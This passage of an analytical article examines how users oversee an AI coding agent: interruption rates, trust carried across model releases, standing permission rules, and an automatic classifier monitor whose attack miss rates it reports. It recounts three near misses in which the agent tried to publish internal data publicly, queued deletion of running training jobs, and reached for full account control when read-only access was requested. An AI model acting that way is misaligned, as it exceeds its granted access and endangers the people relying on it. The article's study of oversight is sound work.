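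Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and the most experienced interrupted about 9%. Anthropic infers that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This could well be a better way of monitoring, but only if the people who stop approving are the ones who interrupt, and the averages cannot show whether they are. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run without approvals, and all sessions have the same number of turns. Users might interrupt 15% of turns in those sessions and 5% in the rest, a pattern that would support Anthropic's view. The overall rate would be 9%. It would also be 9% if users interrupted 15% of turns in the sessions with approvals and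 none in the sessions without them, but then nobody would be intervening where the agent had the most freedom.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching harm. In about a third, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving every step.

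The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so the rise from 20% to 40% probably overstates how much a typical user changes.

Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that trust followed results. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the first test, but an intervention is not the same as a check. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if staff watch it just as closely.

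Evidence on how stakes affect oversight comes from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in 87% of the simplest actions but 67% of those that served the most complex goals. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, and a complex task is not necessarily a dangerous one. Anthropic also had its model Claude rate groups of actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. If the ratings are sound, people give agents less freedom where mistakes would do more harm.

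### Trust carried from one model to the next

The fourth test is whether monitoring increases again when the agent changes. An AI agent can change overnight, because its maker can release a new model under the same name. If users treated a track record as belonging to the model that earned it, they would monitor the agent more closely for a while after each release.

Anthropic's data show no sign of renewed caution when a new model is launched. In the longest one in a thousand turns, Claude Code's working time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, without the dips that renewed caution would have produced. Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced a jump at each launch, and suggests that users were gradually building trust, attempting more ambitious work and benefiting from improvements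 to the product.

Carrying trust over to a new model can be reasonable, because a user may be judging the company instead of the model. If the company's past updates went well, the next one probably will too. For the employer who stopped reviewing after eight clean months, reviews become worthwhile again if there is more than about a 4.8% chance that an update has made the agent's reliability as uncertain as a newcomer's. If she starts with a uniform prior about how often updates do this, she needs 19 harmless updates in a row before she can skip reviews after the next one. Claude Code's users had seen far fewer new models than that in four months, although they may have had test results or other people's experience to draw on.

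The curve is also a rough measure of trust. It is a seven-day average, which would hide a day or two of caution, and users do not all switch models on the same day. A user may also watch a 45-minute run from start to finish. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived and people returned to work projects. A better test would follow the same users on similar tasks in the weeks before and after a model release, and compare how often they approved the agent's actions, read its output and interrupted it.

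Standing permissions offer a clearer way for trust to pass between models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule approving some kinds of system command in advance. It put the share whose rules allowed any command at 5%, and the share whose rules were nearly as broad in practice at another 43%. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

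Such a rule applies to a type of command rather than a particular model, so it stays in force when the model changes. Once the user decides to reduce monitoring, it stays low without another decision. This is a simple delegation ratchet, and it doesn't require bargaining or loss of skill. In the same report, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

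When the agent still asked for approval, users gave it 97% of the time. Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This contrast is weaker evidence of reflexive approval than it seems, because people can reasonably disagree about the best plan, while most commands are routine and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. The experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence about attention, because refusing was always the right answer.

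Two users can leave the same record for different reasons. As before, suppose a check takes ten cents' worth of a user's time and a harmful command would cost her $10,000. One user has thought about it and believes that one command in a million is harmful, so a check would save her at most a cent. Another has never considered the question and is tired of clicking. Both write the same permission rule to avoid checking. If the true rate is one in a million, the second user has made the right choice by luck. If it is one in 10,000, a check that catches even half of the harm is worth 50 cents, and the first user has made the wrong choice because her estimate was too low. A researcher could not tell the two users apart from their settings files, but could learn a good deal by asking users what error rate they expect.

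### An automatic monitor and three near misses

Anthropic's newer default replaces a human check with the automatic classifier described earlier, and parts of the design would restore some monitoring. The broadest standing permissions do not apply while the classifier is active, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

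People seldom have to step in under such a system. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, says that its own classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of conversations in that mode interrupt the user at least once. Users who are interrupted so rarely have little chance to notice if the classifier gets worse, so somebody has to test it separately. Anthropic tested its classifier with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

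Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Because these are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, the classifier's share would look lower if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for minor problems, even if the danger were the same. Users also chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

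Three near misses inside Anthropic show what the classifier is meant to stop. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, during a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, somebody asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

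A record of successful uploads or billing requests would have given little warning of these actions, at least two of which began with a routine request. The classifier judged each action itself and stopped it before it took effect, so detection did not depend on harm appearing first. But Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate a product it was promoting, and because they are all successes, we can't tell from them how many similar actions got through.

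The company has since described tighter controls, including a ban on sending data outside, which the classifier can never waive, and a check on whether code is being sent to a public destination. It does not say whether the near misses led to these changes, so the changes are only weak evidence that monitoring recovers after a failure.

Outsiders struggle to apply the tests to other companies' agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records the agent's actions, but only 6 made clear at what points a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only 2 explained how to undo or repair a wrong action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. Most of the 63 were also research papers, which may have had no reason to discuss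 repairs. Still, a customer who relied on such documents could often confirm that a log existed without learning whether anyone would act on it in time.
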